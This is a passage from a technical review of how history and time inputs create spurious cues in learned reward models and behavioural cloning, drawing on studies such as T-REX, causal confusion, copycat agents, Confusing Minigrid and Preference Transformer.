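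Both segments contain the same values of t, so the f terms cancel and training does not push f in either direction. If all episodes are also the same length, f adds the same total to every policy's score, so no policy can exploit it.

The cancellation fails in three cases, which some invented numbers can illustrate:

- The segments start at different times. If f rises by 0.001 per step, and one 25-step segment starts 100 steps later than the other, the later segment gains 0.001 × 100 × 25 = 2.5 points. That is enough for a predicted preference of 92%.
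- The segments have different lengths. A constant bonus of 0.05 per step gives a 200-step run 2.5 points more than a 150-step run, and so the same 92%.
- Time interacts with the state. A term like f(t) × g(s) does not cancel, because the two segments pass through different states at the same time. The reward in the Timer task has this form, but so does a false rule such as extra credit for being near the target before step 30.

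A neural network that receives both t and the state can represent interactions between them, so the cancellation fully protects only a model that scores the two separately and adds the results. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a close parallel in language models. Both responses in a comparison share the same prompt, so a feature of the prompt cancels out if it only adds to the score. They argue that its effect is rarely that simple. For example, how concise a response should be depends on whether the prompt asks for a summary or for creative writing.

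Matching segments by start step protects less against false cues from event flags than from clocks. Two segments that start at the same step can follow different events, so a bonus for "has already passed the doorway" can still affect their comparison.

The clips being compared sometimes start at different times by design. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked runs by comparing clips of equal length. For most of its Atari games, the clip from the better run never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This worked better than choosing clips at random, probably because it avoided comparing the end of a bad run with the beginning of a good one and encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration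 in seven of eight games. But a reward model with a step count could have satisfied nearly all of these comparisons by scoring later steps higher, whatever happened in the game. The T-REX model had no step count and saw four frames at a time, with the score and the number of lives blacked out.

A time term that cancels in training can still change what the policy does. The simplest case is a constant, which cancels between segments of equal length whenever they start. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider a grid world in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding two points to every step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the agent now gains a point per step, so the best policy never goes to the goal. In their experiments on grid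 worlds whose episodes could end early, the standard preference model performed catastrophically with both human and synthetic labels unless they added a stopgap.

Researchers have to set the constant another way. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forces all rewards to be negative in an aircraft-landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success, so that the agent has no incentive to delay landing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding certain segment pairs to the training data reduced the problem. The problem also occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that always-positive rewards made episodes run to the time limit.

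Equal lengths are hard to arrange with language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, so its length depends on the policy.

### Chance matches

Some cues predict the labels by chance. Suppose a reward model could use any of M cues, and each cue favours one segment or the other in every pair at random, with equal probability. The chance that a given cue agrees with all N labels is 1/2^N, so on average M/2^N cues match every label. With 20 pairs, that average is about 0.001 for a thousand cues and about 954 for a billion.

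A long history can supply a very large number of cues. A record of 30 yes-or-no events has about a billion possible subsets, and a flexible enough model could base a cue on any of them. However, each additional preference pair halves the number of cues expected to match every preference by chance. Getting that number below 0.01 takes 17 pairs for a thousand cues and 37 for a billion, so a million times as many cues requires only 20 more pairs.

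Partial matches that arise by chance take more labels to rule out than perfect ones, but they also become rarer as labels are added. Among coin-flip cues, nearly 3% will agree with at least 60 of 100 labels, but fewer than one in a billion will agree with at least 600 of 1,000.

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is often false. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) used 12 ranked runs per Atari game, which give 66 comparisons. By the formula, even a billion cues would have practically no chance of producing a perfect match. But a cue that assigns one number to each run only has to put 12 runs in the right order, and a random ordering does that once in about 479 million tries. Among a billion such cues, about two would match all 66 labels. History features often work this way, because a memory of how a run began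 persists through every later step. Removing these matches requires more runs, rather than more comparisons between the same runs.

Collecting more runs in the same way will not remove a correlation that comes from how the runs were produced. For example, if skilled agents reach a doorway sooner than clumsy ones, they will do so in the new runs too.

### Why good runs have similar histories

Most datasets contain runs by agents of different skill. Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from successive stages of an agent's training, and Tien and colleagues had an expert take random actions at different rates. Skill affects both the early and late steps of a run, so the two are correlated.

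A history reveals much more about a policy's skill than a single step does. Suppose half of the runs come from a skilled policy that gets each step right 90% of the time, and half from a poor one that gets each step right 50% of the time. Seeing one correct step raises the probability that the policy is skilled from 50% to 64%, while seeing nine correct steps out of ten raises it to 98%. A reward model that remembers ten early steps can therefore identify the policy almost with certainty, and so predict which of two later segments people will prefer. The model doesn't need this information if it can see clearly what happens in those later segments, but otherwise it can use the memory as a substitute.

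Good runs also tend to reach events earlier. For example, every route to a target might lead through a doorway, which a skilled agent passes at step 20 of a 100-step run and a clumsy one at step 80. If the two are compared at the same random step, a flag that records whether an agent has passed the doorway identifies the better agent 60% of the time and is otherwise the same for both, so it never favours the worse one. But a reward model that rewards the flag at every step will also reward an agent that walks through the doorway and stops.

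The length of a run can be a strong cue too. *Safe Imitation Learning* reports the following results for Beam Rider, a game in which the player shoots enemy ships. Policies A to D come from successive stages of training, and the last policy does nothing. The final column is the predicted return divided by the length.

| Policy | Average length (steps) | True score | Predicted return | Predicted return per 1,000 steps |
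|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,373 | 481 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| B | 1,413 | 703 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| C | 2,390 | 1,829 | 45.5 | 19.0 |
| D | 2,965 | 2,587 | 57.6 | 19.4 |
| Do nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | 1.0 |

Among the first four policies, better play goes with longer games. The policy that does nothing lasts until the emulator times out, and it has the highest predicted return. Its average score per step was low, about a nineteenth of policy D's, but it took 34 times as many steps. The reward model did not have step count as an input, and length affected the total only because the model adds up scores over steps. The fitting procedure may also have contributed, since it required the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative total and so may have favoured positive scores.

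A cue's correlation with performance can reverse as the agent improves. In Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, the best demonstration that Brown and colleagues used lost by six points and the average one lost by about 16. Among losing players, the better ones presumably hold out longer. The learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and the policy trained on it lost by two points on average, which was better than any of the demonstrations. The cue was therefore useful at that level of play. But a really strong player wins quickly, and a reward for long games would count against it.

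A learned memory can pick up such traces without anyone choosing them as inputs. In the Key task, Early and colleagues found that the memory states separated runs with the key from runs without it, as they should, but also grouped runs by which of two places the agent had started from. The true reward does not depend on the starting place. The model still predicted rewards accurately, but a later layer could have used this information. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* builds a similar trace into the environment itself, using a glass of water whose ripples show whether the agent has just moved.

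People's judgments can add further correlations. Christiano and colleagues told the people who compared Atari clips not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. If people follow this instruction, the past doesn't affect their choices, but they may find it hard to follow. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment partly by whether it improves the agent's prospects, and found that a model based on this idea predicted human choices better than one based on summed rewards. In their example, one car speeds towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward within the segment, but most people would probably prefer the second. A model that can only add up rewards may explain such choices by assigning reward to whatever tends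 to accompany progress, including features of the past.

### When extra inputs do no harm

More inputs do not necessarily make a reward model worse. An irrelevant feature is harmless if the data show that it is irrelevant, or if the learner relies on the true cause even when the irrelevant feature would explain the data equally well.

The navigation tasks of Early and colleagues meet the first condition unusually well. All their runs came from random actions, so no run came from a more skilled policy than another. They also controlled how often each kind of outcome appeared. For Timer, they sorted runs by the number of steps spent in the treasure zone before and after the reward changed sign, which gives 2,601 combinations, and accepted at most ten runs of each into a dataset of 5,000. For Key, a quarter of the runs never collected the key, a quarter collected it but missed the treasure,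 and half collected the key and reached the treasure. Models with memory recovered the history-dependent reward accurately from these data, although they learned from numerical totals, which contain more information than comparisons.

A few well-chosen examples may be enough to correct a false cue. In Breakout, the reward model in *Safe Imitation Learning* predicted a return of 41.2 for a policy that never released the ball, compared with 13.9 for the best of four partly trained players. When the researchers added two runs to the ranking, one by this idle policy at the bottom and one by a very good policy at the top, the prediction for the idle policy fell to −5.0 and the prediction for the best partly trained player rose to 26.3.

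The learner's own preferences can weaken the false cue without removing it. In the two-feature example, suppose the penalty on w_z² is nine times as large as the penalty on w_c². The best weights are then 1.8 for the cause and 0.2 for the history feature. The policy with c = 0 and z = 30 scores only 6, compared with 20 for the good policy, but it could still score higher by pushing z above 100. Setting such a penalty also requires knowing in advance which feature is the cause. Sometimes the task itself helps, as in HalfCheetah, where the model received forward velocity directly and almost nothing else mattered.

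How much variety the data need depends on how the model combines its inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's condition for reliable generalisation requires that every combination of the relevant factors can occur. Ten yes-or-no history features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A linear model needs far less variety, because it learns only one weight per feature. But it cannot represent a reward like the one in Timer, where the same position is bad before step 50 and good afterwards, unless someone supplies the right combination of time and position as an input.

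## What does imitation learning show about adding history?

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations instead of on a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the agent observes. Researchers can test the effect of history by adding past observations to the input while keeping the demonstrations and the rest of the network the same. In several such comparisons, the version with history predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations but performed worse in actual control.

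### Better prediction, worse control

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) popularized the term "causal confusion". Its example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule fits the demonstrations well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When the network drives, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and drives better.

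To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to five tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper, one version of the policy received the previous action as an extra input and the other received random noise. In three Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never earned it. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because in Pong the policy given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played.

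De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from a driving study in which nobody had planted a cue. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies to imitate an expert driver in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. The policies saw the view through the windscreen and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed the car's own past positions. The first two rows below come from the reproduction, and the other two come from the original study.

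| Overhead view | History | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Facing direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Facing north | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| Facing north | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions. A true perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures are evidently average negative log-likelihoods. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, the first network gave the expert's choice among nine actions a typical probability of 37%, and adding history raised that to 43%. Collision rates varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without), but history made driving worse in both views. Wang and colleagues attribute this to behavioural cloning, and expected history to be very useful for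 planning or reinforcement learning.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many of these failures to one cue, the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 300 frames and then drives for 300. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only on the frame where the driver sets off. When the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action, which was to brake, so the car never moves.

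They expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the network can recover past actions from past observations. Two successive camera frames show how fast the car is moving, which reveals much of what the driver was doing, so the network doesn't need to receive the actions themselves.

One test for copying trains a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, without observations. If a clone has learned to copy its past actions, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's. This was true for all six simulated robots tested. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for the clone in HalfCheetah, 8 times smaller in Hopper and nearly 40 times smaller in Humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to the expert also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

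A clone that smoothed out random variation in the expert's actions would also be easier to predict, so predictability doesn't prove copying. Even if the clones did copy, history may still have done more good than harm. These policies saw joint positions but not velocities, so a second frame contained information they needed. Adding it raised the reward in five of the six tasks, though only negligibly in Hopper. In HalfCheetah the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert.

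A follow-up by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gives a rough condition for when training will favour the copycat:

training error of the best-performing policy > fraction of frames where copying fails

The formula assumes an error of 1 each time copying fails. If the expert changes action in 1% of frames, the copycat has an error of 0.01. It fits the data better than the best-performing policy if noise in the demonstrations gives that policy an error of 0.02. More demonstrations of the same kind would change neither number. The condition isn't exact, since a third policy might fit better than both and also perform well.

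### Ways to stop the copying

In the 2020 study, Wen and colleagues tried to remove the cue from the network's internal features. An encoder turns the observations into features, and the rest of the network predicts the expert's action from them. A second network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. But the previous and current actions are usually similar, so hiding everything about the previous action would also hide much of the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore also gave the adversary the current action, so that the encoder is trained to hide only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't provide.

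In Hopper, removing information about the previous action increased the error in predicting the expert's next action more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but the reward rose from 293 to 683. This is better evidence of harmful copying than the predictability test because control improved once the information was removed. The reward rose to 1,086 when the researchers also limited the total amount of information in the features.

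The keyframe method reweights the training examples without changing the network's architecture. Wen and colleagues first train a copycat model to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, then give more weight to the frames where it makes large errors. These are typically the moments when the expert responds to something new, such as a light turning green.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) train a separate memory network to predict the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. While the driver keeps braking, the change is zero, so storing the previous action does little to help the network predict it. The policy receives the memory network's features together with the current image.

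All of these methods use only recorded demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues instead let the policy act, or ask the expert further questions, to find out which inputs matter. If each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train a single network to represent a policy for every graph:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, and the graph G is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and sets the others to zero. During training, G is random. Afterwards, the researchers run the policy for one graph, record its total reward, and fit a linear model that estimates how much keeping each input raises or lowers that reward. They then choose the next graph with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w contains those estimates, and repeat. In the other version, the expert labels the states on which the policies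 for different graphs disagree most.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes by running policies. In Atari, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 variables, and expert queries did not work. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisance features. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs by rotating them, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

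### When the learner sees its own behaviour

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. In the experiments they examined, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. Behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs, caused here by the policy's own actions.

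A small error can grow because one mistake may take the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the policy errs on a fraction ε of steps, its expected extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε instead of Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 instead of 0.1. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Easy: the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data removes the error and cloning works.
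- "Goldilocks": the network cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε, where u is the largest cost of a single wrong action. A simulator can show which states the learner visits, and giving those states more weight in the old demonstrations removes the factor C, apart from errors in estimating the weights.
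- Hard: the learner reaches states that the expert never visited, and needs new labels from the expert.

They found that most standard benchmarks are easy. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the expert in nearly every task. Adding the previous action did not lower the score in MountainCar (−105.4 with it, −107.8 without), one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had seen a large drop. In Walker2d the average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but the results varied too widely to rule out chance. The harm from history therefore depends on the network and how well it is trained, as well as on the inputs.

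The two accounts are compatible. De Haan and colleagues also say that a false cue becomes harmful only under distribution shift, and a network can rely on one without any hidden confounder. The accounts differ mainly in whether they recommend identifying the right inputs or correcting for the shift.

History can help the learner when the expert knows something the learner cannot see. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull, so it needs history to work out which lever is correct.

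Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and that 20% of the feedback is wrong. The learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets negative feedback. This feedback is four times as likely if lever 3 is wrong as if it is right, so the odds that lever 3 is correct should fall to a quarter of what they were. But a cloned policy treats every past action as the expert's, and the expert is 36 times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is correct as when another lever is. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 36/4 = 9, and the learner keeps pulling the wrong lever. If the expert were right only half the time and only 5% of the feedback were wrong, the odds would instead be multiplied by 4/19, and the learner would try another lever. Swamy and colleagues found abrupt switches of this kind between success and failure as they varied the two error rates.

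A learner that treats its own actions as interventions leaves out the factor of 36. It can learn to do this by training on-policy, meaning on its own behaviour. The DAgger algorithm runs the learner, collects the expert's actions for the states the learner reaches, and adds them to the training data. Swamy and colleagues proved that on-policy methods can match the expert's long-run average if history eventually reveals the hidden context and early mistakes are recoverable. With cloning, early mistakes can keep performance low for the rest of the episode.

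They then tested both methods on simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. Five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse but caused no sharp decline in DAgger's performance. History also eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions on its own runs. This doesn't show that history substantially improves control, and the results come from only four training runs per method. But they suggest that the harm comes from combining history with training on someone else's behaviour.

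### Robots that need to remember

Many newer robot tasks are impossible without history. In an example from *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a robot watches a video of a cube being moved and must then move the cube in the same way. It faces the same scene whether the video showed grasping or pushing. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that a policy with memory succeeded 78.0% of the time on average across five real-robot settings, while a policy without memory collapsed when progress was not visible. According to *ActMem* (2026), most models that turn images and instructions into robot actions still use only the current observation.

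Policies given history can also depend too little on their previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test with a single previous action. Older policies, trained by regression, again copied more than the expert did. But diffusion policies, which gradually remove noise from random numbers to produce an action, produced actions that depended far less on previous actions than the expert's did.

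Torne and colleagues therefore train the network to predict past actions as well as future ones, which encourages it to keep the information that the adversary was meant to remove. On four real-robot tasks, policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history but without the new training objective had near-zero success on three of the four tasks, while policies with both averaged 70%.

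In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on four other real-robot tasks. Their own method uses a vision-language model to pick keyframes, such as the moment a drawer opens, and gives the policy only those frames and the current one. The table lists success rates.

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | Past-action prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
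| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Scooping marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Searching drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

Adding plain history hurt performance in two tasks and improved it in two others. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert demonstrations contain few of the fumbles and retries that a robot produces when it acts on its own. They tested this in a simulated task where the robot enters a seven-digit password and must keep track of its place. When they trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, its count became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's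 own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. A memory feature that contains exactly the right information in the training data can therefore become a false cue elsewhere.

In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with plain history worse, but with enough of them the policy matched the keyframe method.

### From imitators to reward models

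A reward model does not act, so its score for one step does not affect its input at the next, and it cannot get stuck repeating an action as a cloned driving policy can at a red light. It also cannot rely on copying the previous step's label, because people judge whole segments rather than single steps. The size of the failures in cloned policies is therefore a poor guide to how badly history will affect reward models.

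But the policy trained on the reward model creates a slower feedback loop. As the policy learns to earn higher scores, it produces new histories, which the reward model then has to score. An imitator reaches unfamiliar histories through its own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward histories that the reward model overrates. The problem could therefore be worse for reward models in this respect, even though they never receive their own outputs as inputs.

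The lever game is a closer parallel to the doorway example than the red light is. A reward model could treat an early passage through the doorway as evidence of skill, but if a new policy goes through because the model rewards it, the passage is no longer evidence of skill. In causal notation, the model has estimated P(good later steps | doorway passed), but scoring the new policy requires P(good later steps | do(doorway passed)), where "do" means that something other than the usual causes brought the event about. The cloned policy makes the same mistake when it treats its own random pull as evidence of what the expert knew.

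The coverage problem should also apply to reward models with memory, since they have to interpret histories too. A model that counts events correctly in the training runs might miscount them when a new policy fumbles and retries.

The remedies carry over less easily to reward models. The counterpart of DAgger is to collect new preferences on the policy's own behaviour, but each comparison provides much less information than an expert who names the right action at every step. The version of de Haan and colleagues' search that runs policies is even harder to adapt because it needs the true reward of each trial, which is normally unavailable.

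## What happens when reward models are actually given history?

The evidence is mixed, and there is less of it than in imitation learning. In one benchmark, a cue from the recent past is correlated with success, and policies trained on the learned rewards often fail. Recurrent reward models have recovered history-dependent rewards fairly accurately, although one learned to infer a past event from something that was merely correlated with it. Transformer reward models have sometimes outperformed models that score each step separately on the same human labels, but better tuning of the latter removed much of that advantage.

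### Ripples in a glass of water

The glass of water mentioned earlier comes from Confusing Minigrid, six grid-world tasks introduced in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of the tasks, the agent has to reach a goal cell while holding the glass. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stays still, so the current observation contains information about the last few steps.

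In a run that goes straight to the goal and stops there, the water settles just as the agent succeeds, but it would settle wherever the agent stopped. A reward model that gives high scores for calm water will therefore also reward an agent that never leaves its starting cell.

The ripple tasks differ in what lies between the agent and the goal. In Empty, nothing does. Lava has a row of lava cells with one gap, and the agent loses a point for standing on lava. In Dynamic Obstacles, obstacles appear in random cells. The designers expected these obstacles to help the reward model, because an agent that has to stop mid-grid produces calm water without having succeeded.

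The researchers collected data using three versions of an agent from different stages of its training on the true reward: one almost random, one in between and one expert. They limited runs with a return of 5 or less to 10% of the data, reasoning that serious failures are expensive to collect in practice. This probably left few runs in which an agent stood still in the wrong place. The standard method learned a reward from 300 comparisons, then trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five seeds for this method and for IMPEC, the researchers' own method.

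| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |

The large standard deviations suggest that some seeds succeeded and others failed outright. In Lava, for example, three seeds at 18 and two at −5 would give a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 12.6. The researchers attribute the failures to reward models that treated the spurious feature as the goal.

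IMPEC, short for Information-Guided Preference Chain, tries to prevent this by choosing its questions carefully. Its reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Drawing ten sets of weights gives ten reward models that are all plausible given the answers so far. IMPEC also keeps a chain T of runs in order of preference. For each candidate run ξ, it estimates how much the run's rank ψ in the chain would reveal about the weights θ:

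I = H(θ | T, ξ) − H(θ | ψ, T, ξ)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high when the ten models disagree about where the run belongs. An agent standing still in the wrong cell should be such a run, since models that rely on calm water would rank it high and models that rely on position would rank it low.

IMPEC then finds the run's place by comparing it with runs already in the chain. Every placement yields extra labels, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Sorting 30 runs by binary search takes at most 119 comparisons and gives 435 ordered pairs if there are no ties. However, one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong part of the chain and mislabel many pairs, and the experiments kept noise low.

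The statistical support for IMPEC is weak. No ripple task has a p-value below 0.05. The only p-value below that threshold is 0.01, for Lava-Position, a task where the misleading cue is the goal's usual location. In another comparison with 25 seeds, the standard method produced six failed policies (those with a return of 10 or less) and IMPEC produced two. The reported p-value is 0.082, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12.

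More data also helped the standard method. Some seeds still failed with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 the variation between seeds fell to IMPEC's level. This fits the earlier argument about rare exceptions to a false cue.

It is unclear how much of the failure comes from the ripple, because the study reports no version of these tasks without it. Tien and colleagues ran a similar control for Reacher. Some of the low returns could come from the reinforcement learning or the small number of comparisons. It is natural to predict that an agent would stop anywhere, but the study identifies failures by their returns and does not report what the policies did.

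The results with obstacles are also inconclusive. If the reward model had learned from the obstacles that calm water can occur anywhere, the standard method should have come closer to IMPEC in Dynamic Obstacles than in Empty, but it earned 61% of IMPEC's return in Dynamic Obstacles and 71% in Empty.

### Timers, keys and charge levels

In Confusing Minigrid, the true reward never depends on the past. Early and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a reward model without history cannot be right. Besides the Timer and Key tasks, they used three others:

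- Moving: the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed, so its position depends on how much time has passed.
- Charger: the agent gains 0.02 units of charge for each step in a charging zone, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone pays the current charge.
- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft earns reward for spending 50 steps on a landing pad, and after that for taking off and hovering.

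They fitted a step-by-step network and three recurrent networks to the same runs. The recurrent design that did best overall passes the current state straight to the output layers, so the memory state only has to carry information about the past. In Key, its mean squared error in predicting a run's total reward was 0.39 (a typical error of about 0.6 points), compared with 7.76 (about 2.8 points) for the step-by-step network. More data could not have fixed the step-by-step network's error, because it has to give the treasure the same score whether or not the agent has the key.

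Accurate totals did not guarantee accurate scores for individual steps. The simplest recurrent design predicts only a total, so its score for each step was calculated as the change in the running total. In Key, it predicted totals slightly better than the best overall design, with an error of 0.36. But its error on individual steps was 0.010, almost as bad as the step-by-step network's 0.011 and ten times the best overall design's 0.001. A policy trains on the step scores, so this difference matters more than the one in totals.

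Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned memory states as extra inputs. With the best design, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward and true memory state, and in Timer and Lunar Lander they did better. Agents trained with any of the three recurrent designs learned to land the spacecraft, but only those trained with the best design reliably learned to hover. They scored around 200 points from hovering, while the others almost always scored none.

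Some errors in the learned reward may have helped. In Lunar Lander, the true reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone, but the learned reward was higher in the upper half, where a spacecraft is less likely to sink out of the zone. The learned reward was also slightly negative near the edges of the environment, where episodes can end early.

The conditions were favourable because the labels were exact totals and the researchers had balanced the data by outcome. However, the models also tolerated noise. On almost every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels between runs before the best design became as inaccurate as the step-by-step network with perfect labels.

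Lunar Lander is the closest to an ordinary dataset, because its runs came from agents at different stages of training rather than random actions. It was also the least reliable task. Some of the recurrent models got stuck at a high error early in training, and the published prediction errors cover only the best five of ten models.

### A key that the agent never collected

Early and colleagues also report what I think is the clearest example of a reward model's memory of the past becoming inaccurate. They tested their best Key model on a few hand-written runs. In one, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and waits there until the episode ends, which should earn nothing. At first, the model's memory state was in the region for agents in the treasure zone without the key. As the agent waited, the state drifted into the region for agents with the key, although nothing relevant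 had happened.

The researchers call this causal confusion and suspect it came from how they balanced the data. In half of their runs, the agent collected the key and then reached the treasure, but they didn't reserve a group for agents that visited the treasure without the key. Agents without the key therefore probably very rarely stayed long in the treasure zone, so a long stay could serve as evidence of having the key. The researchers suggest that adding a fourth group might have reduced the problem.

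Balancing by outcome therefore removes only the correlations that someone thought to include in the classes. A model with memory can find others. The correlation in this case involved the length of a stay, which a step-by-step model cannot measure.

However, the agents trained on this kind of model still did well in Key, perhaps because the error didn't make skipping the key more rewarding. An agent with the key earns reward from its first step in the treasure zone, while an agent without it has to wait for the memory state to drift. If, for example, fetching the key takes 15 extra steps and the drift takes 40, fetching the key earns more reward even under the mistaken model. If the drift took only five steps, skipping the key would earn more.

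A step-by-step model would make a worse mistake here, because it cannot withhold reward from an agent without the key and would reward that agent from its first step in the treasure zone. Memory introduced a new false cue in this case, but the resulting reward was still closer to the true one.

### Transformers trained on human comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They also dropped the assumption that people weigh every step equally. The value of a segment with H steps is

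V = Σ w_t · r_t

where the score r_t depends on steps 1 to t and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1. The difference in V between two segments then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. In a maze task, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, events that a person would probably notice too.

The policy trains on r_t alone, without the weights, so it may optimize scores that the preference labels barely constrain. If a step's weight is near zero, its score can be badly wrong with little effect on the predicted preference, but the policy still receives that score in full.

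The authors themselves made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset, each between two three-second clips of 100 steps. They then trained policies with offline reinforcement learning. Their baselines were a step-by-step network and an LSTM based on the design of Early and colleagues. The table gives average scores over eight runs. For AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and for the Hopper and Walker2d locomotion tasks, a score of 100 means expert performance. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates.

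| Tasks | Step-by-step | LSTM | Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer did best in all three groups, but access to history alone cannot explain its lead. The LSTM also had access to every earlier step in the segment, yet it was far behind the transformer in AntMaze and slightly behind the step-by-step network with the robot arm. The transformer differed from both other models in its weights and its architecture.

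Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with labels that summed the true reward of each step. These labels don't depend on how earlier steps affect later ones, so the history was redundant and any use of it risked adding a false cue. The transformer still scored 50.0 in AntMaze, compared with 26.3 for the step-by-step network, and the two were nearly equal in locomotion (80.1 and 79.6) and with the robot arm (77.6 and 77.3). The LSTM did better than the step-by-step network in AntMaze and locomotion but worse with the robot arm, at 73.4, mostly because of one dataset on which its results varied widely. Redundant history therefore did little visible harm, at least to policies that stayed close to the recorded data.

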